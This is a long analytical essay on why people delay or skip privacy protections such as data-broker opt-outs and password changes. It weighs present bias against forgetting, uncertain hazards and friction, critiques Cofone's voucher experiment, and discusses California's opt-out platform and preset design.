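Some people keep whatever setting they start with. Present bias produces the same behaviour when switching takes effort, but not when people are paid to switch. Cofone describes a survey by McDonald and Cranor in which most people in one group would not pay a dollar to prevent behavioural advertising, and most people in another group would not accept a dollar to allow it. Present bias could explain why the first group refused to pay, but it should have made the second group more willing to take the money. These were survey answers, not purchases, but they suggest that people tend to keep what they have.

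A person who thinks opting out of data brokers' lists is useless does not plan to do it. Evidence that brokers had deleted people's details might change her mind, but a reminder would not.

People may also fail to act because the company has made the act hard. This is difficult to separate from present bias, which gives extra weight to immediate effort, but the size of the obstacle helps. If an opt-out is worth 5 cents a day, a naive person with a β of 0.83 puts it off as soon as it takes more than about 24 seconds at the average American wage. A time-consistent person would still do it if it took four hours. Present bias is therefore a plausible reason when an extra half-minute stops people who say they want the protection, but it isn't needed to explain why people give up when they have to contact 650 brokers separately, which takes about 54 hours.

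### An unknown risk can look like present bias

People may also seem impatient about the near future because they don't know how risky it is to wait. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) describes a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may arrive and eat them all. If the hazard (the chance in each period of losing what one is waiting for) is the same every day and the bird knows it, the bird should discount the berries by the same proportion for each day of waiting. This is ordinary discounting with δ, which doesn't lead the bird to change its mind.

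In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou considered what happens when the hazard is constant but unknown. Suppose a shop promises Ruth a reward, and she thinks the weekly chance that the promise falls through is equally likely to be 0 or 10%. The chance that the reward is still there after one week is ½ + ½ × 0.9 = 0.95, which is her discount factor for the first week. The chance is ½ + ½ × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.674 after ten weeks and 0.657 after eleven, so her discount factor for the eleventh week is 0.657 ÷ 0.674, or about 0.97. It is closer to 1 because, if the promise has lasted ten weeks, the chance that the weekly risk is 10% has fallen from 50% to 26%.

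Ruth would take $100 today over $104 next week, because she has only a 95% chance of receiving the $104, which makes it worth $98.80 to her. But she would choose $104 in eleven weeks, worth $68.32 to her today, over $100 in ten weeks, worth $67.43. A researcher who asked her both questions on the same day might conclude that she was present-biased, although she has no self-control problem.

In Sozou's general version, she considers many possible hazards and weights each by how likely she thinks it is. Let λ be the hazard and f(λ) the weight she gives it. As *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains, her discounting is exactly hyperbolic if

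∫ f(λ)e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

This holds when f is an exponential distribution with mean k, so she thinks small hazards are more likely than large ones. Here t is the length of the wait. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* states explicitly that the formula does not include a dislike of waiting. Only the risk of losing the reward reduces its value.

Cofone applied this argument to privacy in his 2014 paper. In an example adapted from Sozou, a promised treat has a ½ chance of still being available after one month, ⅓ after two and ¼ after three. Cake is worth 2 and wine is worth 3. A rational person prefers cake now to wine in a month, which has an expected value of 1.5, but prefers wine in three months (0.75) to cake in two (0.67). Cofone argued that people who say they value privacy and then give it up for a small reward may be reacting sensibly to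 a risk whose size they do not know. He pointed out that, unlike the present-bias explanation, this one depends on an assumption about people's circumstances rather than about people themselves.

Dasgupta and Maskin had already found a gap in Sozou's explanation. It covers someone who answers two different questions on the same day, but not someone who changes her answer to one question as the date approaches, like the person who puts off seven hours of work on 1 April and has to do eight at a later date. They argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite, because if nothing has cancelled the job by 1 April, she should think a later cancellation less likely than she did before and be even more determined not to wait.

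By the arithmetic above, she should be as determined as before, because she took this into account when she first compared the two dates. Either way, she keeps to her plan. If the shop's offer is still open in the tenth week, getting $104 a week later is worth $101.31 to Ruth, so she still prefers it to $100. In Cofone's example, after two months, getting the wine a month later is worth 3 × ¾ = 2.25, so the person choosing still prefers it to the cake.

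Dasgupta and Maskin instead propose uncertainty about when a reward will arrive, which does produce changes of mind. Suppose the blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The raspberries are worth 10 and will ripen by day 10, and the blackberries are worth 11.5 and will ripen by day 15. Each crop has a 5% chance of ripening on any earlier day, and the crows have about a 5% chance of arriving each day. By Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the raspberries are worth 7.0 at the start and the blackberries 7.4, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened by day 10, the chance that the blackberries will ripen early has fallen from 75% to 50%. They are now worth 9.6, so the bird switches to the raspberries, which are worth 10.

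Dasgupta and Maskin show that the same reasoning can lead a person to put off an unpleasant task even though it will be worse later. But she isn't making a mistake and would not want to restrict her later choices. The model also fits Ruth's form poorly, because she chooses the day she fills it in and so knows when the trouble will come.

They then suggest that evolution gave animals and people urges suited to uncertain arrival times, and that these urges mislead them when the times are certain. In experiments, some pigeons chose a larger, later meal and then often switched to a smaller, earlier one. Many of these pigeons eventually learned to peck a key that removed the option to switch. In this account, uncertainty explains why present bias exists, so a person who keeps putting off a ten-minute form would still be present-biased.

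Distorted beliefs about risk can have similar effects. Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011) argue that people discount later periods less steeply when future income is uncertain and they misjudge probabilities. Researchers can check for such causes by asking only about future dates. In the β-δ formula, a person with present bias is as patient when choosing between weeks one and two as between weeks ten and eleven. Someone who faces an unknown hazard becomes gradually more patient as the dates get further away. *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* reports that discounting is often hyperbolic even when no option is immediate, which present bias can't explain, and attributes this to people's doubts about which choice is best for them.

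### When the unknown thing is a harm

In Sozou's model, a person risks losing a reward, whereas Ruth doesn't know how likely the brokers' lists are to harm her. In his 2026 article, Cofone points out that the argument reverses when the uncertain event is something bad. People may reason that since nothing bad has happened yet, perhaps nothing will, and give the vague harm less weight than the immediate trouble of acting.

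Learning from a lack of harm can explain why a sensible person never acts. Suppose the lists are either harmless or carry a 10% risk each week of a scam that would happen only once and cost Ruth $20. She thinks the two are equally likely, and δ is 1. She expects to lose $10 in the long run, so the form is worth $6 of her time. After ten weeks without a scam, the chance that the lists are dangerous has fallen to 26% and the expected loss to $5.17. Someone who first hears of the form then would be right to leave it blank, because the expected loss is less than $6. Many people's details were probably on sale for years before they heard of any form.

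The same reasoning does not explain why Ruth would put the form off. If she waits a week and then fills it in, she has a 5% chance of losing $20 and a 95% chance of spending $6 worth of effort, an expected cost of $6.70. Filling it in today costs her $6. If the harm is greater than the trouble of the form, acting after a wait of any length is worse than acting today, so a time-consistent person in this position fills in the form at once or never.

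Waiting can be sensible if the threat might go away by itself. Suppose the lists cause Ruth 20 cents' worth of nuisance a week, and she thinks the weekly chance that brokers stop selling her details for good is equally likely to be 0 or 10%. Waiting a week costs her 19 cents on average but has a 5% chance of saving her the $6 of trouble of filling in the form, which is worth 30 cents, so she waits. The longer the sales go on, the less she expects them to stop. After eight weeks, she puts the weekly chance at 3%, which is worth only 18 cents, so she fills in the form. She might also wait if she expected news about whether the lists were dangerous.

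In these cases she can say in advance what she is waiting for, and she acts when it happens. Ruth has said "this weekend" about fifty times without expecting or learning anything new about the brokers. An unknown hazard explains well why some people decide not to protect themselves, but it does not explain people like Ruth.

### Why completion dates are not enough

An observer who knows only when people finished a task can't separate present bias from sensible waiting. Suppose two of Ruth's neighbours, Anna and Clara, would each gain 5 cents a day from having filled in the form. Anna is time-consistent. The form usually takes her $6 worth of trouble, but one day in 25 she has a free afternoon and it takes $1 worth. If she waits for such a day, she can expect to lose about $1.25 in benefit and $1 in trouble, which is less than the $6 of acting today. Clara is naive and has a β of 0.83. The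 form always takes her $6 worth of trouble, but one day in 25 her present bias disappears and she fills it in. Each has a 4% chance of acting on any given day, so their completion dates have the same distribution.

Heidhues and Strack prove a general version of this for tasks with a deadline. They assume that the costs and benefits of acting vary at random from day to day in the same way throughout, and that the observer knows the exact chance that a person acts on each day. People then become more likely to act as the deadline approaches, with or without present bias, because fewer days remain on which acting might be easy. Any pattern of this kind is consistent with any values of β and δ, for both fully naive and sophisticated people, because some set of costs and benefits would produce it. The observer can therefore never rule out a β of 1, which means no present bias.

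Researchers get around this by assuming a shape for the distribution of costs, but their estimates then depend on the shape they choose. In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, the person is time-consistent (β = 1), and the observer knows the true δ and the average and spread of the costs. The observer's estimates of β still range from 0.56 to 0.82 across four common shapes. Some of the wrong shapes fit the data so well that the observer would be unlikely to notice the error.

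It would help to know what people would pay to have someone else do the task immediately. Anna would pay up to about $2.25, because she expects the form to take that much effort if she waits. Clara expects to spend $6 worth of effort tomorrow, so she would pay $5 or more. As the deadline approaches, a person waiting for an easy day should also become less willing to wait more quickly than someone with present bias. Even this method needs a lot of data. In Heidhues and Strack's example, five periods of data on what people would pay reveal almost nothing about β, while twenty are enough to estimate it closely if the observer already knows δ.

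### Forgetting and putting off together

Heidhues and Strack assume that nobody forgets the task. *On the Interaction of Memory and Procrastination* (Ericson, 2017) studies people who may both forget and procrastinate. The longer they delay, the more likely they are to forget. If Ruth has a 5% chance each week of forgetting the form for good, she has a 64% chance of having forgotten it after 20 weeks. A time-consistent person who planned to wait that long would set a reminder. A naive person expects to fill in the form this weekend and sees no need for a reminder, which is how Ericson explains why people don't set them.

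Forgetting also distorts estimates of present bias. When Ericson put realistic values into the model, it predicted that far fewer people would act at the deadline if they could forget than if they had perfect memories. A researcher who assumes perfect memory will misjudge how strong people's present bias is, because some of those who seem to have refused the task will only have forgotten it.

People may also respond to deadlines because they know they forget things. Altmann and colleagues varied the deadlines and rewards that a dental clinic gave its patients for arranging a check-up. Patients with fairly tight deadlines were more likely to act than those with none, and they acted earlier. The researchers attribute this to limits on memory and attention, so a deadline's success does not prove present bias.

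### Signs that separate the causes

The most useful sign of procrastination is that a person sets a date for acting, misses it and sets another. People who do not care, do not know about the form or think it useless do not set a date. People who forget may miss the date, but they set a new one only when something reminds them. People who are waiting for news or an easy afternoon can give that as their reason. The sign is not conclusive, because people who repeatedly underestimate how busy they will be also miss their dates and set new ones. It therefore helps to find out what Ruth did on the evening she had set aside. If she watched television, she had ten minutes to spare, so a lack of time does not explain the delay.

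Wanting a commitment device is another sign of procrastination. A person facing an uncertain hazard would prefer to stay free to react to news, and Cofone based his 2026 experiment on this contrast. But only people who foresee their bias want commitment, so Ruth's lack of interest in it doesn't show that she is unbiased. Ericson and Laibson (2018), reviewing research on choices over time, note more broadly that people can give priority to the present without wanting to commit themselves.

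Someone's attitude to deadlines is even harder to interpret. Heidhues and Strack prove that if costs and benefits vary in the same way every day, even a person who foresees her present bias never wants an earlier deadline. With a costly task, for instance, she can use the extra day to put off the effort. Declining an earlier deadline is therefore not a sign that someone is unaware of their present bias. Yet many students in Bisin and Hyndman's experiment set themselves binding deadlines. They may have expected the work to become harder to fit in later, or may have had some other preference.

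A rarer and stronger sign of procrastination is that a person chooses an option that is worse in every period than another she could have had. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example whose numbers also suit a privacy task. Suppose a bank requires each customer to review her data settings once in the next three weeks. In the first week she can do it with one tap, which takes no effort and brings a later benefit of 1. In the second week she can use a fuller menu, which takes 5 units of effort and brings a later benefit of 8. In the third week she has to confirm the existing settings by post, which takes 1 unit of effort and brings no benefit.

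A naive customer with a β of ½ values the tap at 0.5 and the menu a week later at 1.5, so she waits. In the second week the menu feels worth ½ × 8 − 5 = −1, and the letter a week later feels less bad at −0.5, so she waits again. She ends up making an effort for no benefit, although the tap would have given her a benefit without any effort. A time-consistent customer would never do this if she knew the options and remembered them.

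Sophisticated people can make the same kind of choice when rewards are immediate. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person can act in the first period at a cost of 1 for no reward, in the second for a reward of 5 now and a cost of 8 later, or in the third for a reward of 1 at no cost. With a β of ½, she knows she would give in to the second option if she waited, so she takes the first. Both examples require the person to act exactly once, and the observer has to know what each option is worth to her, which is seldom possible outside an experiment. A similar sign that is easier to observe is a person changing the date on which she plans to act because someone has added or removed a day she wasn't going to use.

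Finally, an observer can compare how people respond to reminders and deadlines. A reminder without a deadline should help a forgetful person a great deal. A naive procrastinator already has the form in mind and will usually decide to do it tomorrow, though she may act if the reminder arrives on a day when the task is easy. A distant deadline without a reminder should help the procrastinator, who acts on the last day, but not the forgetful person, who misses it. A tight deadline helps both, as the dental patients suggest, so it does little to distinguish them. Someone who would refuse the task even if the choice were now or never will also let the deadline pass, whether or not she has present bias.

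The table shows what each cause would tend to produce by itself. Several often apply to the same person at once, and someone who puts off a form in January may have forgotten it by June.

| Cause | Misses a date and sets a new one | Wants to bind herself | Takes an option worse in every period | Reminder without a deadline | Distant deadline without a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias she does not foresee | Yes, repeatedly | No | Possible | Usually waits again | Acts at the last moment, if the task is worth doing even then |
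| Present bias she foresees | Rarely | Often | Possible | Little effect | Acts by the deadline, if the task is worth doing even then |
| Does not mind, or expects little harm | No | No | No | No effect | No effect |
| Does not know of the option | No | No | Only through ignorance | Acts soon, because it informs her | No effect |
| Forgets | Only after something reminds her | May set a reminder | Only by forgetting | Acts soon | Often misses it |
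| Keeps what is preset | No | No | Possible | Little effect | Little effect, unless she has to choose |
| Thinks acting is useless | No | No | Only if she is mistaken | No effect | No effect |
| Company makes the act hard | May start and give up | No | No | May try and give up again | Little effect |
| Uncertain hazard | No, unless she learns something new | No, prefers to stay free | No | Little effect | Acts if the expected harm exceeds the trouble |

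## What experiments and surveys on privacy choices have found

To test whether present bias keeps people from protecting their privacy, a researcher would measure the bias, ask people when they plan to do a particular task, and then record whether they do it. Nobody seems to have done all three with the same people. Researchers have instead compared people's impatience with their habits, followed people who said they would change a leaked password, and offered people money for their data.

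### Impatience and protective habits

Acquisti and Grossklags (2005), in *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making*, describe an anonymous online survey completed in May 2004 by 119 people, who were each paid $16. They called it a survey of e-commerce preferences to avoid attracting people with strong views on privacy. Respondents were 24 on average, and all were or had been in higher education. On a question about discounting that did not mention privacy, 39.6% answered as if their β was 1, and 44.0% gave time-inconsistent answers. The other 16.4% fitted neither group.

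At least 75% of respondents had done something to protect their privacy, but some methods were much more common than others. About 54% had joined the do-not-call list, while 82.3% had never put an alert on their credit report, which warns lenders to check an applicant's identity. Even among respondents who were particularly worried about card fraud and identity theft, only 25.9% used credit alerts.

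Acquisti and Grossklags noticed that fewer people seemed to use a protection the longer the harm would take to be felt. Unwanted calls are a nuisance within weeks, but identity theft may come years later. They thought this pattern was compatible with present bias. But β, the present-bias parameter, discounts a harm in three years no more than a harm next month. The model can still produce the pattern if people think a day without a credit alert harms them less than a day of unwanted calls, because a naive person decides whether to wait by how much harm one more day will do her.

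Lack of knowledge also explains part of the failure to use privacy protections. Of respondents who had never used a credit alert, 34.2% did not know they could. More than 65% of all respondents could not name a way to send an email that only the recipient could read, and 67.0% had never encrypted an email.

The survey's main limitation is that the article does not report whether the 44.0% with time-inconsistent answers were also the ones without credit alerts. Acquisti and Grossklags call their evidence on this point "indirect, preliminary" and write that researchers generally need experiments to confirm such theories.

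The loyalty-card figures that Cofone attributes to an experiment also come from this survey, and the original numbers are less dramatic. About 54% of respondents were highly concerned about privacy in general, and another 36% moderately concerned. Fewer than 50 people were highly concerned about companies collecting details such as their name and address. Of these, 87.5% had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details.

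A later survey compared impatience with behaviour. In *Implementation of Information Security Controls Now or Later*, Søgnen, Szekeres and Snekkenes asked 135 employees of three Norwegian organisations to choose between smaller sums tonight and larger sums 10 to 75 days later, and calculated a discount rate for each person. They also wrote two versions of the task about security. One asked, for example, whether people would rather spend 21 minutes on a security measure immediately or 60 minutes in 14 days. Employees then reported how long they had used five protections, including two-factor authentication and a password manager, or whether they planned to use them.

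None of the three discount rates predicted this behaviour. The correlation for the money version was 0.04, although with 135 people the true figure could be as high as 0.2. A six-question scale of attitudes to security explained 22% of the differences between people in this behaviour. But that scale partly measures the behaviour itself, since one of its statements is about being extremely motivated to take all the steps needed to keep one's accounts safe.

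The study's failure to find a link with impatience is weak evidence that none exists. Søgnen and colleagues followed up with the organisations and learned that most of the protections were preset for every employee, so even employees who procrastinate had them. More than half of the respondents worked in IT or information security. On the impatience measure that used minutes of work, at least half of all respondents got the highest possible score, so it could not distinguish between them. In the money questions, the smaller sum was always available that night, so the discount rate reflects both present bias and ordinary impatience.

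Wei, Gao and Zhai (2025), in *The Impact of Data Control and Delayed Discounting on the Public's Willingness*, used a similar money questionnaire with 257 people on a Chinese survey platform. Discount rates had no correlation with willingness to share health data (−0.01). But when people share their records with a hospital, both the better care and the possible leak come later, so it is unclear how present bias would affect their choice. Participants also only stated their willingness and did not actually share any data.

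Even if present bias does lead people to neglect their privacy, a well-designed survey of this kind might find no correlation. When the benefit is small, the size of β matters less than how well people foresee their bias, which none of these surveys measured. The missing correlations therefore may not count against the model, but a survey of discount rates could hardly have supported it either.

By contrast, the review *The Role of User Behaviour in Improving Cyber Security Management* reports that people who scored high for procrastination on a questionnaire about decision-making were less likely to follow security advice. However, the security score came from a scale of intentions, and naive procrastinators intend to follow the advice but put it off. People who think of themselves as disorganised may also judge all their habits harshly.

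### Changing a password after a breach

Changing a leaked password takes a few minutes now and may prevent harm later, which makes it a good case for studying delay. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes a study run in the summer of 2022. The researchers looked up American volunteers' email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a database of leaked account details. They showed each person one real breach that had exposed a password and recommended changing it. Some participants also read about the risks, some read instructions for changing it, and some read both.

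Of the 1,386 participants who had not already changed the password, 62.6% said they intended to change it. Two weeks later, 27.2% of the 1,175 people who answered a follow-up survey said they had done so. Even if everyone who changed the password had intended to, more than half of those who intended to change it had not done so.

A person with present bias would behave like this, but so would many others. Almost 45% of participants thought they had no account with the breached site or were not sure. Of those who had an account, 87% logged in once a year or less. The five most common reasons for leaving a password alone were that the account was dormant, did not exist, held nothing sensitive or did not matter, or that the person had taken some other step. Zou and colleagues combined the answers from both surveys, so these reasons include those of people who never meant to act. Procrastinators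 may also have given a more respectable reason than delay. But some people did try to act after learning of the breach. Of these, 89 could not get into the account, and another 89 deleted it, which protects them better than a new password would.

Most people changed the password almost at once or not at all. Those who changed it took a median of one day and an average of 1.5. This counts against one kind of delay, in which everybody waits for an easy moment and has the same chance of finding one each day. For 27% to act within two weeks, that chance would have to be about 2% a day, and those who acted would have taken about a week on average.

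A naive person with a steady β behaves this way, since she either acts today or keeps postponing. So does someone who forgets about the password after closing the survey, which Zou and colleagues suspect happened to some participants. They did not ask those who had failed to act whether they still meant to, which would have helped to distinguish procrastination from forgetting. A two-week delay is also weak evidence of naivety, since even someone fully aware of her present bias can tolerate a longer one when the benefit is small.

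The best evidence for present bias in this study is the difference between what people planned and what they did. People who had used the same password on other accounts had about three times the odds of intending to change it as people who had not, but their odds of having changed it two weeks later were no higher. This fits a naive person, who considers the whole danger when she makes a plan but only the danger of one more day when she decides whether to act tonight. However, the estimate for action is rough, and reusers' odds of acting could have been anywhere from half as high as other people's to 75% higher. Reusers also had more accounts to update, which could be another reason they did not act more often.

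Reading about the risks raised the share of people who intended to act from 58.2% to 67.3%. Reading both texts raised the share who reported acting from 22.7% to 31.1%. These two increases were statistically significant when Zou and colleagues compared the groups in pairs, but the differences among all four groups together were not.

The odds that a person changed their password fell by about 11% with each year since the breach, which fits the uncertain-hazard theory better than present bias. Zou and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which people took the absence of harm as a sign that they need not act. But older breaches are also more likely to involve abandoned accounts, whose passwords people have little reason to change.

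All these figures are self-reported. Zou and colleagues offered $1 for a screenshot of the email confirming the change, but only 24% of those who reported a change sent one. Some had deleted the email, and others did not want to share it.

Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?*, studied recorded behavior rather than self-reports. Software recorded, in scrambled form, every password that 249 volunteers typed into websites on their home computers in 2017 and 2018. Sixty-three of them had an account on one of nine sites that announced a breach in that period. Only 21 changed their password on the breached site, two of them within a month of the announcement and eight within three months. Yahoo had announced that its breach affected every account, yet 31 of its 49 users in the study kept their old password.

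These slow password changes look more like procrastination than the quick responses that Zou and colleagues found. However, the software could detect a new password only when the person next typed it, and some of the later changes may have been unrelated to the breach. Bhagavatula and colleagues also did not know who had heard about the breach. In the study by Zou and colleagues, 82% had not known about the breach that affected them, so ignorance could account for much of the inaction.

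The passwords on other sites are more revealing, because the people who changed a breached password had presumably just been thinking about passwords. They had on average 30 other accounts with a similar password. Within a month, 14 of the 21 had changed at least one of these, and those 14 had changed four on average. They may have changed a few and planned to do the rest later, or they may have changed the ones for important accounts, such as their bank and email, and decided that the others didn't matter.

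### Cofone's voucher experiment

Cofone's experiment, published in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, is the only one that sets out to separate present bias from uncertainty in a privacy choice. The survey firm Qualtrics recruited 357 Americans for a one-minute survey about coffee and a few personal details. Participants were then offered a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let the researchers publish their name and favourite drink on a website, or a $5 voucher if they kept those details private. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the website. Everyone received the voucher a week after that email, regardless of when they chose.

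In the control group, waiting was free. In a second group, the vouchers were worth $1 less to those who waited, and in the third they were worth $1 less to those who chose at once.

| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Chose to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Deciding early costs $1 (120) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

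Cofone expected people tempted to give up privacy to pay to lock in the private voucher, and people uncertain about their choice to pay to keep it open. Ten percent paid $1 to lock in privacy, and 14.4% paid $1 to wait. The share who waited fell by 7 percentage points when waiting carried a charge, which was not statistically significant, and rose by 39 points when deciding early did. He concludes that if people discount future privacy, it is "primarily (although not necessarily exclusively)" because they are uncertain about the risk.

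The data do not support this conclusion. The difference between 14.4% and 10% is 17 people versus 12, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time (z = 1.04). Cofone accepts that these numbers are small and puts more weight on the 39-point rise, but people in that group got an extra dollar for waiting. They saw on screen that their voucher would increase in value if they replied to the next email, and it came on the same day either way. Someone who was certain about what she wanted would also wait a week for the extra dollar.

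The 39-point rise also looks larger than the 7-point fall partly because more people could move in that direction. In the control group, 78.2% decided at once and could switch to waiting, while only 21.8% waited and could switch to deciding at once. Half of the early deciders switched when deciding early cost $1, and a third of those who waited switched when waiting cost $1. The one-third estimate is so imprecise that the two shares could easily be equal.

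Cofone estimates that 10% of people cared enough about deciding early to give up a dollar for it, but he counts only those who chose privacy. Another 29.2% took the $6 voucher and disclosed at once, although they could have waited and received $7 for the same disclosure. In total, 39.2% paid to decide early, far more than the 14.4% who paid to decide later. Most of them can't have been protecting themselves from temptation, since they chose to disclose. They probably wanted to get it over with, as Cofone suggests about the early deciders in the control group, or feared they would miss the email. About a quarter of those who paid to decide early chose privacy, a similar share to that among early deciders in the other two groups, so the 10% may have had the same motive.

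The experiment also gave present bias very little chance to appear. Cofone describes it as a "low-temptation environment" because the vouchers came later for everyone. The voucher and any harm from disclosure both lay in the future, so β reduced them equally. A woman who puts that harm at $3 prefers the $5 voucher both during the survey and when the email arrives, so she has no reason to restrict her later choice, however strong her present bias is and however aware of it she is.

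Handing over the vouchers on the spot would have helped less than one might expect. Let d be the harm she expects from disclosure, and suppose the later voucher feels like an immediate reward. When the email comes, she gives in if 7 − βd > 5, or d < 2/β. A week earlier, giving in is worth 7 − d to her, so she would take $4 to lock in privacy only if d > 3. Both conditions can hold only if β < ⅔. Most estimates of β are higher, so people with typical present bias would not have bought the commitment at a price of $1.

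Cofone notes that naive people are unlikely to pay for either option and will take the larger payment. The experiments on unpleasant work suggest that most people foresee only part of their bias. If so, the group he was looking for is small, and many of the 60.8% who waited for a more valuable voucher could be present-biased people who saw no need to commit.

Cofone's experiment also gave participants little to be uncertain about. He deliberately chose harmless information and told participants what he would not publish, so that they would not expect real consequences. This was a sensible way to measure how much people value privacy for its own sake, but it also removed most of the unknown risk that his theory depends on. He had no group that could wait without receiving new information, which would have shown whether people waited for the information. When waiting was free and came with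 information, 78.2% still decided at once.

Cofone could reply that the absence of temptation strengthens his case, because more than half of the control group agreed to the disclosure although their reward was two weeks away. This is the experiment's most useful result. It shows that people will give up personal data without an immediate reward, which counts against attributing every disclosure made for a small reward to present bias. It doesn't show that uncertainty was the reason, because people may not mind strangers knowing that they like iced coffee. Small details of presentation can also shift such choices. In an earlier gift-card experiment that Cofone cites, 57.8% chose the larger card when the smaller one was listed first, and 73.3% did when the larger one was.

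He also notes that privacy groups complain about hidden data practices and seldom about people's lack of willpower. Social network users do not usually promise themselves to stop sharing and then fail, as dieters do, although he calls this observation casual. Finally, he argues that people change their privacy choices when they get clear information, whereas a tempted person already has the information she needs. This last argument is weak, since a present-biased person also responds to news about the size of a harm. The point about dieters is better and may well hold for disclosure, but it does not carry over to chores, since most participants in the password study said they would act and most of them did not.

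Cofone limits his claim to disclosure. He notes that he did not test whether people are tempted to use an app that then collects their data, and that his results do not rule out other biases. Ruth's situation differs even more from his voucher study. Nobody offers her anything for leaving the form blank, and his participants had no unpleasant task to put off beyond answering an email.

### Opting out, notices and settings

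As of late 2026, no study seems to have directly tested whether present bias affects opting out, reading notices or changing settings. Acquisti and Grossklags asked the same people about discounting and about opting out through the do-not-call list, but they did not publish the comparison. They also recruited their respondents less than a year after registration opened, so those who had not joined the list may have done so later.

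There is even less evidence that people procrastinate over reading privacy notices. In the same survey, 41% of people with high privacy concerns admitted that they rarely read privacy policies. They were not asked whether they had intended to read them, so this figure can't show that they were putting it off.

The closest evidence of procrastination over privacy settings comes from research on a similar problem, installing software updates. Søgnen and colleagues summarise several of these studies. Frik and colleagues found that people prefer to update their systems later, and Vaniea and Rashidi found that some people turn off automatic updates because they come at inconvenient times. In experiments by Rajivan and colleagues, most participants delayed or skipped an update even though it was best to install it immediately. These people were putting something off. But an update can interrupt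 a person's work, which may be a good reason to wait until the evening, whereas most privacy settings don't interrupt anything. The cookie-banner experiment by Farronato and colleagues concerns privacy, but it measured the effect of an extra click on people who had to respond on the spot.

California's deletion platform would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could recruit people who have heard of it and want to sign up but have not done so. They could ask half to fill in the form immediately and the other half to agree to fill it in the following Tuesday. On Tuesday they would phone the second group, to rule out forgetting, and let each person choose again. If present bias is the cause, more people should agree to Tuesday than to today, and some should change their minds when Tuesday comes. If people refuse because they do not care or think the form is useless, the two groups should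 refuse about equally often. Researchers could also ask the second group to predict what they would do on Tuesday, to estimate how far people foresee their own delay, which nobody has yet measured for a privacy task.

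## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

Few agencies will run such a test before they act, so designers and regulators usually have to choose a remedy without being sure of the cause. It makes sense to start by making the task easier, because that can help both people who have decided against it and people who keep postponing it. Deadlines, reminders and promises affect only when people face the task, so they help fewer people.

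### Cutting the effort

A naive person with a β of 0.9 will forever put off an opt-out that takes $10 worth of effort and is worth 5 cents a day. Suppose a redesign cuts the effort to 25 cents' worth, or about 25 seconds at the average American wage. As she values them today, waiting a day would now save her 2.5 cents of effort and lose her 4.5 cents of benefit, so she opts out at once.

She opts out only if the effort is valued below about 45 cents, so a company that reduced it from $10 to $1 would remove 90% of the effort and she still would not act. With a β of 0.83, the limit is 24 cents, and even the 25-second version narrowly exceeds it. If she reconsiders weekly, the limits rise to about five minutes for a β of 0.9 and three minutes for 0.83. Real people differ in β and have busy and easy days, so opt-outs would rise gradually as the effort fell. Still, if a modest simplification does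 not increase opt-outs, that is weak evidence that people do not want the protection.

To spare Ruth from entering her details twice, the state would have to keep what she types for the residency check, which would take away some of her privacy. The platform handles its optional questions better. According to CalPrivacy, people can skip details such as a car's identification number and add them later, using a code they receive after submitting the request. Looking up such a number could easily be the largest step in the form, and that is where people tend to stall. But some people will mean to add the number later and never do it.

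Making the task easier also helps people who aren't procrastinating, since a form that isn't worth $6 of effort to them may well be worth 25 cents. The main danger is that a quick fix can make people less likely to do the full job, the same problem O'Donoghue and Rabin found with extra options.

### One request for many companies

Contacting 650 brokers separately, at five minutes each, would take $1,950 worth of effort. If getting off every list is worth 5 cents a day, the total benefit is about $167, or about 26 cents per broker. Each request takes $3 worth of effort, so even a person with no present bias would not make it. California replaced the 650 requests with one, which makes opting out worth the effort.

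A single request solves the problem of scale, but people may still put it off. The form still takes $6 worth of effort, far above the limit at which a naive person stops waiting and acts. Someone who had sensibly decided against writing to the brokers may now plan, every weekend, to fill in the form the next weekend.

California's browser law takes the same approach to websites and covers browsers on both phones and computers (Mahoney, 2026, *California's Opt Me Out Act*). In early December 2026, it was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (PYMNTS, 2026, *California's Browser Opt-Out Law Puts Website Tracking Controls to the Test*). The accompanying rules will come later, since CalPrivacy is taking comments on them until 20 January.

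Some of those rules would protect people who turn on the signal on only some of their devices. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's proposed text, a business that recognises a logged-in customer would have to apply the signal to her account as well as her browser. If she later logged in from a phone that doesn't send the signal, the business could not treat the missing signal as consent. She could therefore put off changing the phone's settings without losing her protection at businesses where she has an account.

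The text protects customers less in loyalty programmes that require members to let the business sell or share their data. When the opt-out signal arrives, the business may ask the customer whether she wants to leave the programme, and if she doesn't confirm, it may ignore the signal for that programme. Present bias pushes her towards doing nothing, because keeping her opt-out takes effort and means giving up a discount, while the loss of privacy comes later.

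### A protective preset

The browser law requires an opt-out signal setting "configurable by a consumer" that a reasonable person can easily find, according to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). This removes much of the effort of opting out, but people still have to turn the signal on themselves and can keep putting it off.

If browsers sent the signal unless people turned it off, she would benefit from the first day and her β would no longer matter. People who like personalised advertising would then be the ones who delay. A naive person who would gain 5 cents a day from personalised advertising, but would have to go to $10 worth of trouble to change the setting, would never change it and would lose about $157, just as the privacy-minded person does now. A good preset is therefore the one that most people would choose if they understood it, and it should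 be easy for everyone else to change.

Gabriel Carroll and colleagues analysed this choice for retirement saving in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009). In their model, an employer should make workers choose for themselves if the workers are very prone to procrastinate and want to save very different amounts. Limited financial knowledge among workers favours a preset. Most people know little about data collection, and by most estimates a clear majority of phone users refuse tracking when an app has to ask. Both facts favour a protective preset for tracking across apps. The case is weaker for cookies, which many people accept even when refusing is just as easy.

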